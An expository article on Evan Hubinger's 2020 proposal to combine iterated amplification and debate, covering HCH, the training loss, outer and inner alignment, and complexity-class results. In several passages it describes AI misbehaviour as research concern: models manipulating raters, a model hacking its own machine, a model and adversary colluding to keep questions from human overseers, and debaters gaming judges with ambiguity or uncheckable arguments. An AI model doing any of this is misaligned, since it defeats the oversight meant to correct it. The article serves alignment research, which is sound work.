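# Evan Hubinger's proposal to combine iterated amplification and debate

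## Amplification, debate and the reason for combining them

On 5 February 2020 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posted *Synthesizing amplification and debate* on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people want. The post proposes training a question-answering model to imitate a human who can consult it, and also rewarding it for winning debates in which each side is a human who can consult the model.

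Researchers at OpenAI published amplification and debate in 2018 as separate answers to the same problem. Developers usually train a model by showing it good answers or by scoring the answers it gives. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, 2018) pointed out that neither method works for some tasks. For example, no single person can work out the best economic policy or reliably tell whether a proposed one is good, and the results take years to appear. A developer can use an easier measure instead, such as how satisfied users say they are, but a model trained hard on that measure may learn to manipulate people into giving high ratings.

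### Amplification

Christiano and his co-authors suggested letting the model help the human who trains it. Suppose the question is which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. The human splits this into subquestions, such as which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The human puts each subquestion to a copy of the model, reads the replies and decides how to weigh them. The weighing involves value judgements, such as how much money it is worth spending to reduce delays, and the model is supposed to learn these from the human along with the facts.

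Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, uses Amp(M) to mean a human answering a question with access to a model M. Imitative amplification repeatedly trains M to give the answers that Amp(M) gives. At the start M produces noise, so the human can answer only easy questions. Once M has learned those answers, the human can rely on it for the easy parts of slightly harder questions. M then learns the new answers, which lets the human answer still harder questions.

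The 2018 paper tests this mechanism on a toy problem in which a rule σ shuffles 64 items and the model must state where item x ends up after k shuffles, written σᵏ(x). The splitting rule is σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)). For example, the question of where x lands after eight shuffles splits into where it lands after four and where *that* item lands after four more. So once M can handle four shuffles, Amp(M) can handle eight, and once M has learned eight from Amp(M), Amp(M) can handle sixteen. On this task and four others like it, Christiano and colleagues found that M learned almost as quickly as a model trained directly on the correct answers. The experiment is good evidence that the loop can run stably, but because a hand-written program played the part of the human, it doesn't show whether people can split up messy real questions in the same way. Harth (2020), in *A guide to Iterated Amplification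 & Debate*, calls the assumption that they can the Factored Cognition Hypothesis, which says that every question breaks down into easier ones whose answers settle it.

If the imitation were perfect, M would answer as a human with access to M would, that M would in turn answer as a human with access to M, and so on without end. Christiano calls the result HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". It is an unlimited tree of humans, each of whom can pass subquestions to the humans below. It is also the fixed point of the amplification operator, the M for which M = Amp(M). Nobody will ever build HCH, since reaching it would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. It matters to developers because it is what the training is aiming at.

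A developer could also use the human-and-model pair as a judge. In approval-based amplification, M proposes an answer, Amp(M) rates it, and training pushes M towards answers that rate highly. This is appealing because people often recognise a good idea they could never have produced. M might propose a transit layout that no human in the tree would have drawn, but it might equally propose one that only sounds good. Hubinger works out that the limit is generally a tree in which humans alternate with models, instead of a tree of humans alone, with each model optimising for the approval of the human-and-model pair beneath it.

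### Debate

In debate, an opponent checks a model's answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game for two agents, which can be copies of one model. Both see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each agent is trained to win.

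"AI safety via debate" uses the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge would side with him at this point. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind. The judge hears only one line of argument from a huge tree of possible arguments about Alaska and Bali. But if both players are strong, each has steered towards the point where the other is weakest, so the judge can learn a good deal about the whole tree from that one line.

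All this depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, an agent that lies will tend to lose to one that exposes the lie, so the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. After training, a user can skip the debate and take the opening answer.

An analogy from complexity theory supports the case for debate. It replaces the judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question q. Alone, H can settle only questions it can compute within that time. If one agent may give it a piece of evidence x, it can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), or whether some evidence passes H's check. If an opponent may reply with y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), or whether some claim survives every possible reply.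 With a polynomial number of turns, perfect players can lead the judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Experts believe this class is far larger than the class of problems the judge could decide alone. The theorem assumes a judge who never errs and players with unlimited computing power, so it mostly shows that the judge's limited computing power need not restrict debate to problems the judge could solve alone.

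It is an empirical question whether lying is harder with people and ordinary language, and the later evidence is mixed. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a problem that Beth Barnes and Christiano identified in 2020: a debater with the wrong answer can build an argument so long and complicated that the honest side has no short rebuttal. Yet in the 2024 experiment, models trained by debating copies of themselves about a story that the judge could not read, and this training made judges more accurate.

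Irving and his co-authors came upon debate while trying to understand amplification better, and they considered the two closely related. Both explore a tree of questions and subquestions, but they differ mainly in who chooses which branch to follow. In amplification, a human chooses, or a model that copies the human's choices, so a flaw that no human would think to ask about can go unnoticed. In debate, an opponent with something to gain chooses, as when Alice brings up the passport because it wins her the argument. The 2018 paper already suggested ways to combine the schemes, such as training amplification's question-asker as an adversary of the answerer, or training debaters partly on statements that humans provide. Hubinger's proposal goes further by putting the amplified pairs themselves into the debate.

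### What Hubinger wanted from a training objective

Hubinger's *Overview*, which appeared in May 2020 and lists the synthesis as a concrete example of its tenth proposal, assesses each proposal on four counts, including outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment concerns whether we would like a model that really were trying to do well on its training objective. Inner alignment concerns whether training produces such a model, since a model can score well in training while pursuing something else. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger distinguished between the loss function a developer trains on and the objective the model ends up following internally. If a transit adviser flatters its raters because flattery earns high ratings, that is a failure of outer alignment. Inner alignment has failed if the adviser has picked up some goal of its own and gives good answers only as long as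 they serve that goal.

The remaining two criteria are training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. A method is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over other developers could use it without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system could do the work that people want advanced AI for. Hubinger counts these alongside safety because a safe method would change little if it were too slow or expensive for anyone to use, or if it produced a system nobody had a use for.

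In a post of January 2020, a month before the synthesis, Hubinger gave outer alignment a more exact form. Let L be a loss function, which assigns each model M a number for how badly it does, and let L* be the lowest value that L takes over all possible models. Then L is *outer aligned at optimum* if

for every M such that L(M) = L*, M is trying to do what we want.

The word "trying" is there because HCH would make honest mistakes, as any group of people does, and Hubinger wanted a definition that could still count it as aligned.

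Hubinger argued that models that reach L* matter, even though no real training run gets there, because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it. A loss that works well for today's models may go wrong when stronger models optimise it harder. If the models with the lowest possible loss are known to be fine, optimising harder at least leads towards an acceptable result. Hubinger conceded that plenty could still go wrong as the loss falls.

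By this standard, Hubinger preferred imitative amplification to its rivals in the January post. The optimum of imitation is HCH, which consists of humans, and a developer can choose their instructions and reason about their interactions. The optimum of approval-based amplification contains models that optimize for approval, and people already game one another's approval all the time. Hubinger doubted that true claims have the advantage in debate, because a false claim can offer fewer points to attack or simply be more persuasive. His deeper objection was that nobody knows what perfect play looks like. To trust it, one would have to understand superhuman performance in a game where people judge arbitrary strings of text.

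This is a strong argument that HCH is easier to analyse but a weaker one that it is safe, because its safety depends on what large trees of humans actually do.

### Why imitation might need a reward

Imitation has its own weakness, which appears when the imitator falls short of what it imitates. This is normal in amplification because, as Harth observes, the model in each round has to reproduce quickly what the human and model together worked out slowly. There isn't always a cleverer algorithm that closes the gap. For example, an HCH tree could play perfect chess by searching every line to the end, but no trained model could copy that.

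Christiano's essay *Against mimicry*, hosted on the website Arbital, had described what can happen then. A human is teaching a robot to stack blocks. The human succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds, and the pile collapses in the other 5%. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it takes ten seconds. It can easily fail in a way that looks just like the human's failures.

If the robot stacks slowly, it does something the human never does, so its chance of matching the human is zero. If it fails every time, it matches the human's behaviour 5% of the time. A score that counts matches therefore favours a robot that never stacks anything. So does the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The divergence of the robot's behaviour from the human's is ln(1/0.05), or about 3, for the robot that always fails. It is infinite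 for the robot that stacks slowly, because the human's probability of stacking slowly is zero. With an added reward of 1 for a standing pile and 0 for a collapsed one, the slow robot scores higher.

The example can be repaired with a distance that counts slow success as closer to quick success than failure is. But choosing that distance means deciding which differences matter, which is most of what a reward does. The choice is harder for written answers. A model too weak to reproduce a long, careful analysis might copy its tone and layout but get the conclusion wrong, or it might give the right conclusion in three blunt sentences. It isn't obvious that a measure of textual similarity would rate the second answer as closer to the original. Hubinger replied "Yep" when a commenter on the synthesis post asked whether this was the reason for adding a reward.

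The idea of training on two objectives at once also came from Christiano. Daniel Kokotajlo's *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* had argued that developers who hope to align AI built with current methods have two bad options. They can train with a safety scheme from the start and fall behind competitors, or they can train a powerful system first and try to adapt it later, when it may have its own goals and resist. Christiano replied in the comments that he normally imagined joint training, in which the developer maintains an agent and a question-answerer side by side, every update improves both, and the question-answerer "knows everything the agent knows". He thought a question-answerer added at the end could not draw on what the agent had learned from its main task, so it would understand less than the agent and be a poor judge of whether the agent was behaving badly.

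Hubinger quotes this comment as his starting point, notes that a single model with a joint objective could replace the pair, and then asks where the reward should come from. Debate was a natural candidate because every debate has a winner and because debate, like the imitation, consists of questions and answers in ordinary language. The shared medium matters because the reward may later be faded out to leave only imitation. In that case, as Hubinger wrote that May, training on the reward is useful only if doing well at the rewarded task correlates closely with imitating HCH well. Skill at giving a human arguments that hold up against an opponent might correlate in this way, though skill at a video game probably wouldn't.

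## The training procedure, step by step

Hubinger's procedure trains a single model, M, but M rarely acts alone during training. Amp(M), the human who can consult M, argues both sides of each debate, decides when to stop and picks the winner. M then learns from what Amp(M) wrote and from which side won.

### One debate

Each round in *Synthesizing amplification and debate* starts with a question from a training set. Amp(M) receives the question and the history of the debate so far, which is empty at first, and gives the next argument. The procedure adds this argument to the history, along with a trace of how Amp(M) produced it. The trace must be detailed enough for someone to inspect the computation later with transparency tools, which are methods for examining what a model computes internally. It would presumably include the human's subquestions, M's replies and a record of M's internal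 activity.

Next, Amp(M) judges whether the argument sufficiently answers the question. If not, Amp(M) gives another argument after seeing the first, and the check repeats. Once an argument passes, Amp(M) decides whether the even-numbered arguments, which form one side of the debate, helped more than the odd-numbered ones, which form the other. The winning side gets a reward of 1 and the losing side gets −1.

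As an invented example, suppose the question is whether to go to Bali or Alaska for a holiday. Argument 0 is for Bali, because the human has learned from M that it is warm in February and that flights are cheap. Amp(M) judges this insufficient because the paperwork hasn't been considered. Argument 1 is for Alaska, because the traveller's passport has expired and a new one takes two months. Argument 2 is for Bali again, because an expedited passport takes two weeks and the trip is six weeks away. Amp(M) judges that this is sufficient and that the even-numbered arguments helped more, so the Bali side wins.

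Hubinger said in reply to a commenter that each argument should include what the debater thinks the answer is. Argument 0 is therefore also Amp(M)'s plain answer to the original question, which is what ordinary imitative amplification would train M to copy.

### Who answers, and how often

The human consults a slightly older copy of M, called the target network, which the developer regularly updates to match M. If the human consulted the latest version instead, every adjustment to M would immediately change the answers that M was learning to imitate.

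The holiday debate takes seven consultations with Amp(M): three for the arguments, three for the sufficiency checks and one for the verdict. A debate of T arguments takes 2T + 1. In the original debate game, a human judges only at the end. Involving a person in every consultation would take a lot of human time, so Hubinger uses M in place of the human some of the time.

Hubinger suggests that M could do this in a fixed fraction of cases, or more often when M is confident, and calls the result "effectively the same". That is true only if M can already do what the human would have done in those cases. Otherwise, M's mistakes become part of the answers it is learning to imitate.

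The synthesis post points to an earlier scheme for deciding when to involve a human. In *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA*, Hubinger (2019) proposed training a second model, the adversary, to predict how well M will answer a given question. (IDA is iterated distillation and amplification, a longer name for amplification.) A human splits a question into two subquestions, and the adversary scores both. M answers the one it is more likely to get right, and the other goes back to the human, who answers it or splits it again. Random noise in the scores makes the procedure occasionally try the other branch. In later rounds, a confidence threshold determines when M can replace the human. For example, if M could already answer questions about February temperatures but was poor on passport rules, the human would handle the passport question.

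A commenter suggested a simpler version, in which a biased coin decides separately for each subquestion, so the human might get both, one or neither. Hubinger thought merging the steps this way was probably a good idea, but he would have changed the threshold over time because the adversary's predictions start out very bad.

The adversary could also help people check M's reasoning. If an answer rests on ten levels of two-way splits, there are 1,024 questions at the bottom, but a perfect adversary could guide someone to a faulty question with only ten choices. Hubinger also noted that if M and the adversary had goals of their own, they could cooperate to keep a particular question from ever reaching the human. The synthesis has the same risk if it uses a learned model to decide which questions get human attention.

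### What M learns from a debate

Write d for the distance between M's answer and Amp(M)'s answer to the same question, according to some automatic measure of how far apart two texts are. Write r for the debate reward, which is 1 or −1, and p for Amp(M)'s estimate of the chance that M will behave catastrophically. The loss is then

L = a·d − b·r + c·p

where a, b and c are weights that the developer chooses. Training adjusts M to make L smaller, so it favours close imitation, winning and a low estimated chance of catastrophe.

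The last term comes from Hubinger's 2019 post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which treats honest mistakes as acceptable, so bad holiday advice alone wouldn't raise p.

Training rewards M for a debate in which Amp(M) wrote the arguments because the human relied on M's replies, and the overview treats those replies as M's actions. If M's reply about expedited passports helped to win the debate, training makes similar replies more likely.

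Now put some made-up numbers on the holiday debate. Let a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 10, and let p = 0.02 for both sides, since it is an estimate about M as a whole. Suppose M's own version of the winning side's argument was at distance 0.4 from what Amp(M) wrote, and its version of the losing side's argument was closer, at 0.3. Then

winner: L = 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.1

loser: L = 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.0

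The winning side has a much lower loss, even though M imitated it less well. If the developer reduces b to zero, the order reverses, with losses of 0.6 for the winner and 0.5 for the loser. The two losses are equal at b = 0.05, where the gap of 2b between winning and losing matches the 0.1 difference in distance. The catastrophe term can outweigh both the distance and the debate result. If a change to M raised p from 0.02 to 0.12, the loss would rise by 1.0, as much as the difference between winning and losing at the original weights.

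### Three ways to combine imitation and reward

This weighted sum is the first of three options in the synthesis post, and developers now use the same form elsewhere. *VLingNav* (2026), which describes a robot navigation system, gives the reward part of the loss a weight of λ and the imitation part a weight of 1 − λ. Without the catastrophe term, the holiday example has λ = 1/3. *VLingNav* mixes the two parts because training on reward alone can be unstable when rewards are rare and tasks are long, while a robot that only imitates may learn to cope only with the situations its expert demonstrated. Rewards are also rare in debate, where there is one verdict for a whole exchange.

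The second option is to limit how far M can be from Amp(M) on average. Hubinger's example is constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a 2017 algorithm. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2023) explains that CPO maximises expected reward while keeping an expected cost below a fixed limit, and also stops each update from changing the model's behaviour too much. Here the cost would be the distance from Amp(M). The average distance in the holiday example is 0.35, so with a limit of 0.5, M would already imitate well enough and only winning would matter. With a limit of 0.2, M would have to become a better imitator first. In a weighted sum, a large enough reward can offset any amount of deviation, which a limit prevents.

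The developer can also include imitation in the reward, so that M receives r − k·d for some constant k. If k = a/b, this ranks the two sides exactly as the weighted sum does. With the weighted sum, if the distance measure is differentiable, the developer can calculate directly how to adjust M to bring its answer closer to Amp(M)'s. When the distance is part of the reward, M must learn this by trial and error, as it does with the verdict. *AMFT* (2025), a method for training language models to reason, connects the two views. It interprets the ordinary imitation loss as an implicit reward for following an expert's steps, then mixes it with a reward for correct answers, using a weight that adapts during training.

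### Moving between amplification and debate

Hubinger calls the procedure a "continuous relaxation" between amplification and debate, meaning that a developer can move gradually from one to the other, for example by changing the weights. Annealing b (reducing it to zero over time) leaves imitative amplification with a catastrophe penalty, while annealing a leaves debate with the same penalty. The choice also determines the kind of model that training is meant to produce, and Hubinger mostly wanted to end with amplification.

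The other setting is the length of the debate. Hubinger says that if the first argument always suffices, the result is pure imitative amplification, and that longer debates bring the procedure closer to pure debate. He especially liked that the length could adjust automatically, since the first argument satisfies Amp(M) when amplification works well and the debate continues when it doesn't.

The claim about short debates is correct. With only argument 0 there is no opponent, so the final question has no odd arguments to compare with the even ones. The developer could skip the reward or always give the opening side a reward of 1, but M can't learn which arguments are better from a reward that never varies. M would therefore be trained only by imitation and the catastrophe penalty.

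Lengthening the exchange doesn't by itself turn the procedure into pure debate, because M still learns to imitate Amp(M) unless the developer also lowers a. If the loss sums the distance over every argument, a longer debate adds more imitation, while the verdict still comes only once.

A more serious problem is that Amp(M) decides whether its own argument suffices. It will ask for more when it notices a gap, but an opponent is most useful when a wrong answer looks right. If Amp(M) had accepted Bali straight away, the passport would never have come up, and M would have learned to give the same incomplete answer.

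Irving and colleagues had warned against this stopping rule. In their holiday example, the debate continues until one side resigns, even if the human already feels able to judge, because the human may have forgotten something important, such as the passport. They also suggested asking for the judge's opinion at several points. If that opinion is still changing back and forth near the end, the debate isn't working.

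A developer could instead fix the number of turns. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where they trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems and criticise its own solutions. In the basic version, the model gives a solution, the same model responds as critic, and a separate, weaker model judges by voting eight times. If six votes accept the solution, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The highest accuracy on new problems was about 75%, compared with 73% when the judge saw only the solution and 77% when the developers trained directly on the correct answers. The larger benefit was that accuracy held up as training continued, whereas without a critic the model learned to fool the judge and became less accurate.

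Giving the solver an extra turn to answer the criticism made up for a weaker judge. But in early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The developers had to limit objections to 150 words. Hubinger's procedure would probably need a similar limit, since it doesn't restrict the length of arguments.

There is also evidence that the first reply matters most. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debates about code and logic puzzles without training the debaters. Removing the later rounds made no measurable difference to the judge, and a single independent critique gave most of the benefit. The paper didn't test whether later rounds help in training. Still, its result suggests a simple repair to the synthesis, which is to always require at least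 one reply before asking whether the debate can stop. The developer would then have to reach pure amplification by changing the weights.

Elasky and colleagues also found that debate helped in only three of their five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. This is a concern for the synthesis, where Amp(M) is both critic and judge, so the critic has no built-in advantage. However, five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and checking a flaw someone has pointed out can be easier than finding it.

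### Will the two sides oppose each other?

A commenter on the synthesis post raised two objections to the loop. The first was that it runs until Amp(M) is satisfied, which might never happen while M is weak. Early in training, M's replies are close to random, and when M stands in for the human, the decision to stop may be random too. Setting a maximum number of turns, as the original debate game did, easily fixes this.

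The commenter also doubted that the reward would teach the even and odd sides to debate each other. If there is a right answer that might convince the judge, M will learn to give that answer on either side. The commenter thought training might just produce a model that was good at ending debates and at making the human's response match its own.

Irving and colleagues allow both debaters to defend the same answer, and two sides that both recommend Bali may both be right. Agreement is a problem when the first answer is wrong, because the other side then has to learn to attack it. Hubinger told a different commenter that he meant the reward to be the usual zero-sum one, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. This gives the odd side a reason to attack, provided the judge counts exposing a flaw as helpful.

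But the stopping rule weakens this incentive. The debate ends as soon as Amp(M) accepts an argument, and Amp(M) will usually name the side that made that argument as the winner. Each side therefore does best by being the first to make an argument Amp(M) accepts, and the opening side gets the first try. The imitation term doesn't help much, because it also trains M to copy a human who may just want to give the traveller good advice.

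These problems look fixable. Kenton and colleagues used one model for both roles but gave it a different prompt for each, with the critic's prompt telling it to examine the solution. Hubinger's proposal prompts M only for the next argument, so M has to infer its side from the history. Irving and colleagues suggested countering any advantage from going first by having both sides speak at once, or by running two debates with the order swapped and judging them together.

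### The general form

The tenth proposal in Hubinger's overview is more general than the synthesis. M still learns to imitate Amp(M) and to lower the estimated chance of catastrophe, but the reward can come from any reinforcement-learning environment in which a human acts with M's help. Debate is one such environment, in which the human's actions are arguments. Another could be a strategy game in which the human asks M for advice and M's reward is the human's score.

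The ninth proposal, debate with transparency tools, has no imitation term. Two copies of M debate directly before a human judge. Each can question earlier versions of the other and inspect their internal workings, and can win by showing the judge evidence of deception. The synthesis also allows inspection, by storing a trace with each argument, but a human helps make the arguments and M learns to copy the result.

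The eleventh proposal uses the reward to train a second model, π, rather than the question-answerer, M. While π learns to do well in the environment, Amp(M) watches for signs that it might do something catastrophic. M learns to imitate Amp(M) and to tell the human enough to predict what π will do and how the environment will respond. If π were learning to book holidays, M would have to explain π's choices well enough for the human to predict the next booking. At the end, the developer discards π and deploys only M.

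## What the finished model would be: outer alignment and performance

Hubinger gives no single verdict on the tenth proposal's outer alignment or performance competitiveness, because the developer chooses which part of the loss remains at the end of training.

### Where training leads

Annealing the debate reward leads to HCH, and annealing the imitation loss leads to whatever wins debates between human-and-model pairs. Hubinger expected most developers to choose HCH because it is easier to understand.

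According to Hubinger, the catastrophe penalty doesn't change the HCH limit as long as some perfect imitator of HCH could convince the overseer that it is harmless. The penalty may even be necessary at the limit. A commenter on Hubinger's January 2020 post imagined a model that gives exactly the right answers but first hacks the computer it runs on. A loss based only on answers would be the same for this model as for a safe one that gives the same answers. Hubinger replied that he would count every channel between the model and the world as part of its output. An overseer who can inspect M's workings might also detect the hacking.

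With imitation as a constraint, M would win as many debates as it could while staying within a set distance of HCH. Hubinger thought this option's safety depended on how the developer measures distance and on how well HCH tolerates small changes. For example, "you can get a passport in time for Bali" and "you can't get a passport in time for Bali" differ by one word, so a crude measure of textual similarity would treat them as nearly identical. If the limit applies to the average distance, M could also copy HCH closely on 99 questions and depart from it completely on the hundredth.

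There is a further gap, because training can measure only the distance from Amp(M). Nobody has HCH to compare with. Suppose M is always within ε of Amp(M), and the human corrects some of M's errors, so that when M is at distance D from HCH, Amp(M) is at most cD away. Then

D ≤ ε + cD, and so D ≤ ε/(1 − c) if c is less than 1.

M is within 2ε of HCH if the human removes half of the error, and within 10ε if the human removes only a tenth. If the human passes on every error, there is no bound. A tight constraint is therefore reassuring only if people are good at noticing when M is wrong.

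### Is HCH safe?

Hubinger argued that because the developer can instruct the humans in HCH, any effort that goes into finding an answer should come from people who are trying to help, rather than from something like an idea that takes over the tree because it is good at spreading. Hubinger also wanted to instruct the humans not to run arbitrary Turing machines, that is, not to work through the steps of just any program. Otherwise the tree could carry out a dangerous computation while each person did a small piece of harmless clerical work.

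Several commenters on the January post were unconvinced. One pointed out that human society is also a large group of humans, yet it often does things no intelligent person would choose. Another concern was that a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat might corrupt one person in the tree, who could then pass it on. Showing each person only a tiny amount of information would make such attacks harder. But people who see so little might have to follow rules mechanically to get anything done, which would bring back the arbitrary programs. Hubinger thought the humans would need to see more, and doubted that the restricted version could do much.

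A more troubling objection came from a commenter who agreed that imitative amplification is probably safer for problems people can solve by splitting them up, but thought many others would require a search for the answer that people rate most highly. One such problem is finding better ways to split questions than humans already use. If HCH runs such a search, it can select answers that are merely persuasive, which is why Hubinger avoided approval-based amplification, but if its instructions forbid the search, it may be unable to solve the problem.

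Hubinger answered the worry about arbitrary programs by saying that forbidding them might make HCH less capable but wouldn't make it less aligned. A commenter replied that this makes safety trivial, since the developer could tell everyone in the tree to answer only simple arithmetic questions, so anyone claiming that HCH is safe also has to say how capable it is. Hubinger called this a good point and restated his view to say that, with real people and careful instructions, HCH is more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned. This claim is easier to defend than the original but less useful to someone who needs the system to do difficult work.

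By 2021 Hubinger had gone further, writing in an online discussion of Eliezer Yudkowsky's objections that HCH was probably not dangerous but probably not capable enough either. Yudkowsky is a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. A commenter arguing from his position had said that if M copies HCH well enough to make far-reaching plans, it also copies whatever makes such planning dangerous, and that otherwise it is too weak to be useful. Hubinger agreed that imitating a deceptive process would produce deception, and said the solution was to imitate a process that wouldn't deceive anyone.

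To get more capability, he suggested replacing HCH's answer with the hypothesis h that maximises

(HCH's prior probability for h) × (the probability of the data if h is true).

HCH would then judge only how plausible each hypothesis was before seeing the data, and the rest would depend on the data. Hubinger thought this standard was still safe to optimise for, provided the model's only objective was to meet it, regardless of the later consequences of its answers. So within two years of proposing the synthesis, Hubinger had come to expect that its preferred endpoint would be too weak.

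In November 2025 Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. It describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than the overseer. People can correct the model and try again if they can read a record of what it did and see what went wrong, but not once its work is too complex or its mistakes are too subtle. Hubinger judged that models had not yet reached that point, where the problem becomes hard. He called for oversight methods that can keep improving without people supplying correct answers. Amplification and debate were both attempts at this, but success with models whose work people can still check wouldn't show that either method works when they can't.

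### When the human mishandles the advice

A commenter on *Synthesizing amplification and debate* doubted that debate's usual equilibrium would survive having a human between the model and the game. The example was rock-paper-scissors, in which an unbeatable strategy is to play each move a third of the time. Suppose M advises a human who dislikes paper, and who plays rock a third of the time when told to play paper. If M recommends rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, the human plays

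- rock with probability r + p/3
- paper with probability 2p/3
- scissors with probability s.

For the human to play each move a third of the time, M must recommend paper with probability 1/2, scissors with probability 1/3 and rock with probability 1/6. Training on the reward would teach M to give this advice because it cancels out the human's bias. But if the developer lets M play without the human, using the same probabilities, an opponent can beat it by always choosing scissors. That opponent wins half the games and loses a sixth, for an average gain of 1/3 a game.

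Imitation has the opposite problem. M learns to recommend whatever the human played, so the human's bias becomes part of the advice, and the human then applies the bias again. If M starts with equal thirds, its probability of recommending paper falls to 2/9 after one round, 4/27 after two and about 4% after five. In the limit, M recommends rock 2/3 of the time, scissors 1/3 and paper never. An opponent who always plays paper would then win 2/3 of games and lose the rest, again gaining an average of 1/3 per game.

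Hubinger replied that he expected M and Amp(M) to be nearly the same in the limit, so annealing towards debate would recover the usual equilibrium. He also wasn't very worried about a difference, because he mostly intended the process to end in amplification. Neither point resolves this example. M and Amp(M) agree only if M never recommends paper, but M must recommend paper half the time for Amp(M) to play each move equally often. Ending in amplification also lets the bias build up.

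The example is extreme, since the human never notices the losses or asks for help with the bias. The commenter suggested that this might not be a problem with any human we would trust to do amplification, and Hubinger agreed. But people have consistent habits, such as softening unwelcome conclusions, and the harm from such a habit, though small in one answer, could become large after many rounds of imitation.

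### How much each limit could do

HCH's performance depends on whether people can break hard tasks into easier ones. Hubinger notes that only the people who provide the training data need this ability, and they could be specially trained. HCH will fail at any task that requires a flash of intuition that no tree of humans could reproduce.

Complexity theory gives a rough way to compare the proposal with debate. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Hubinger makes the same assumptions as the debate theorem, that the human is limited to P (the problems solvable in polynomial time) and the model is arbitrarily powerful. A proposal "accesses" a class if, for every problem in it, the human has a polynomial-time strategy under which any model with optimal loss gives the right answer, even if the human can't check that answer.

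In May 2020, Hubinger suggested that debate might be much more capable than approval-based amplification, since a form of debate reached a class called NEXP while the known result for approval-based amplification was only NP. That July, he revised the comparison in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*:

| Limit | Class it accesses | Problems in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | PSPACE | Those a computer can solve with polynomial memory |
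| Weak HCH, in which people exchange ordinary text | EXP | Those a computer can solve in exponential time |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | Those whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time |
| Strong HCH, in which messages can point to texts of any length | R | All those that some program can always solve eventually |

Each class contains the ones above it. The results are lower bounds, so a method might do better, but PSPACE is also the upper bound for ordinary debate of polynomial length. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, for essentially the same class, the judge needs to inspect only a number of transcript bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question in bits.

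The proof for weak HCH shows how people can direct a computation far too long for any of them to follow. Someone at the top of the tree asks for a program's state at its final step. To answer a question about step i, a person asks a few questions about step i − 1, such as what state the program was in and which symbol it was reading, and then applies one rule. Hubinger's earlier proof put the program's whole memory into each question, so the memory had to be small. In the new proof, people ask about one memory cell at a time. The program can run for exponentially many steps because even a very large step number is short when written down.

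This is close to what Hubinger wanted to forbid, because the people are running a program that none of them can follow from start to finish. They might still be allowed to run a program if someone understood it well enough to know it was safe. But the argument for HCH's power assumes they can run whatever program the problem requires, which conflicts with the restrictions meant to make HCH safe. An HCH that followed Hubinger's instructions might therefore be much less capable than the table suggests.

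Cross-examination came out of experiments in which people debated physics puzzles. In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues found that dishonest debaters exploited ambiguity, claiming later to have meant whatever was convenient. Cross-examination addresses this by saving a copy of a debater when it makes a claim and letting the opponent question that copy later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the opponent is attacking. A dishonest debater therefore has to either settle every detail in advance, which gives the opponent a flaw to find, or risk giving inconsistent answers.

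The debate in the synthesis doesn't include this step. A developer could easily save copies of M, but the debater is Amp(M), which includes a human who can't be copied. Either M would have to replace the human during questioning, or the developer would need another person who hadn't seen the rest of the debate.

Annealing the synthesis to HCH therefore loses none of the theoretical reach of the form of debate it uses, since even weak HCH accesses a complexity class at least as large. Weak HCH falls short only of what Barnes and colleagues had proved for cross-examined debate, which strong HCH exceeds.

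We can learn little from these comparisons about models that anyone could build. A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* argued that physical machines can't solve problems outside P, so no real model will reach these optima, and safety arguments based on the optima don't show that a real model is safe. Hubinger accepted the gist of this but didn't think it was necessarily bad news.

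### Arguments too large to check

Limited computing power causes a problem for debate, which Barnes and Christiano illustrate in *Debate update* (2020) with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. The debaters are asked whether the number has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater runs a test showing that the number isn't prime and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and, separately, that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but would have to locate a factor to find out which. If the dishonest debater keeps dividing the range, the judge will almost always end up checking a stretch that contains no factors.

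Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. But they could construct similar arguments for every physics question they were studying. A debater makes a relevant claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the claim supports the answer, and repeats the process. After enough repetitions, a debater with a wrong answer has many false claims to build on, and neither side knows exactly which ones they are.

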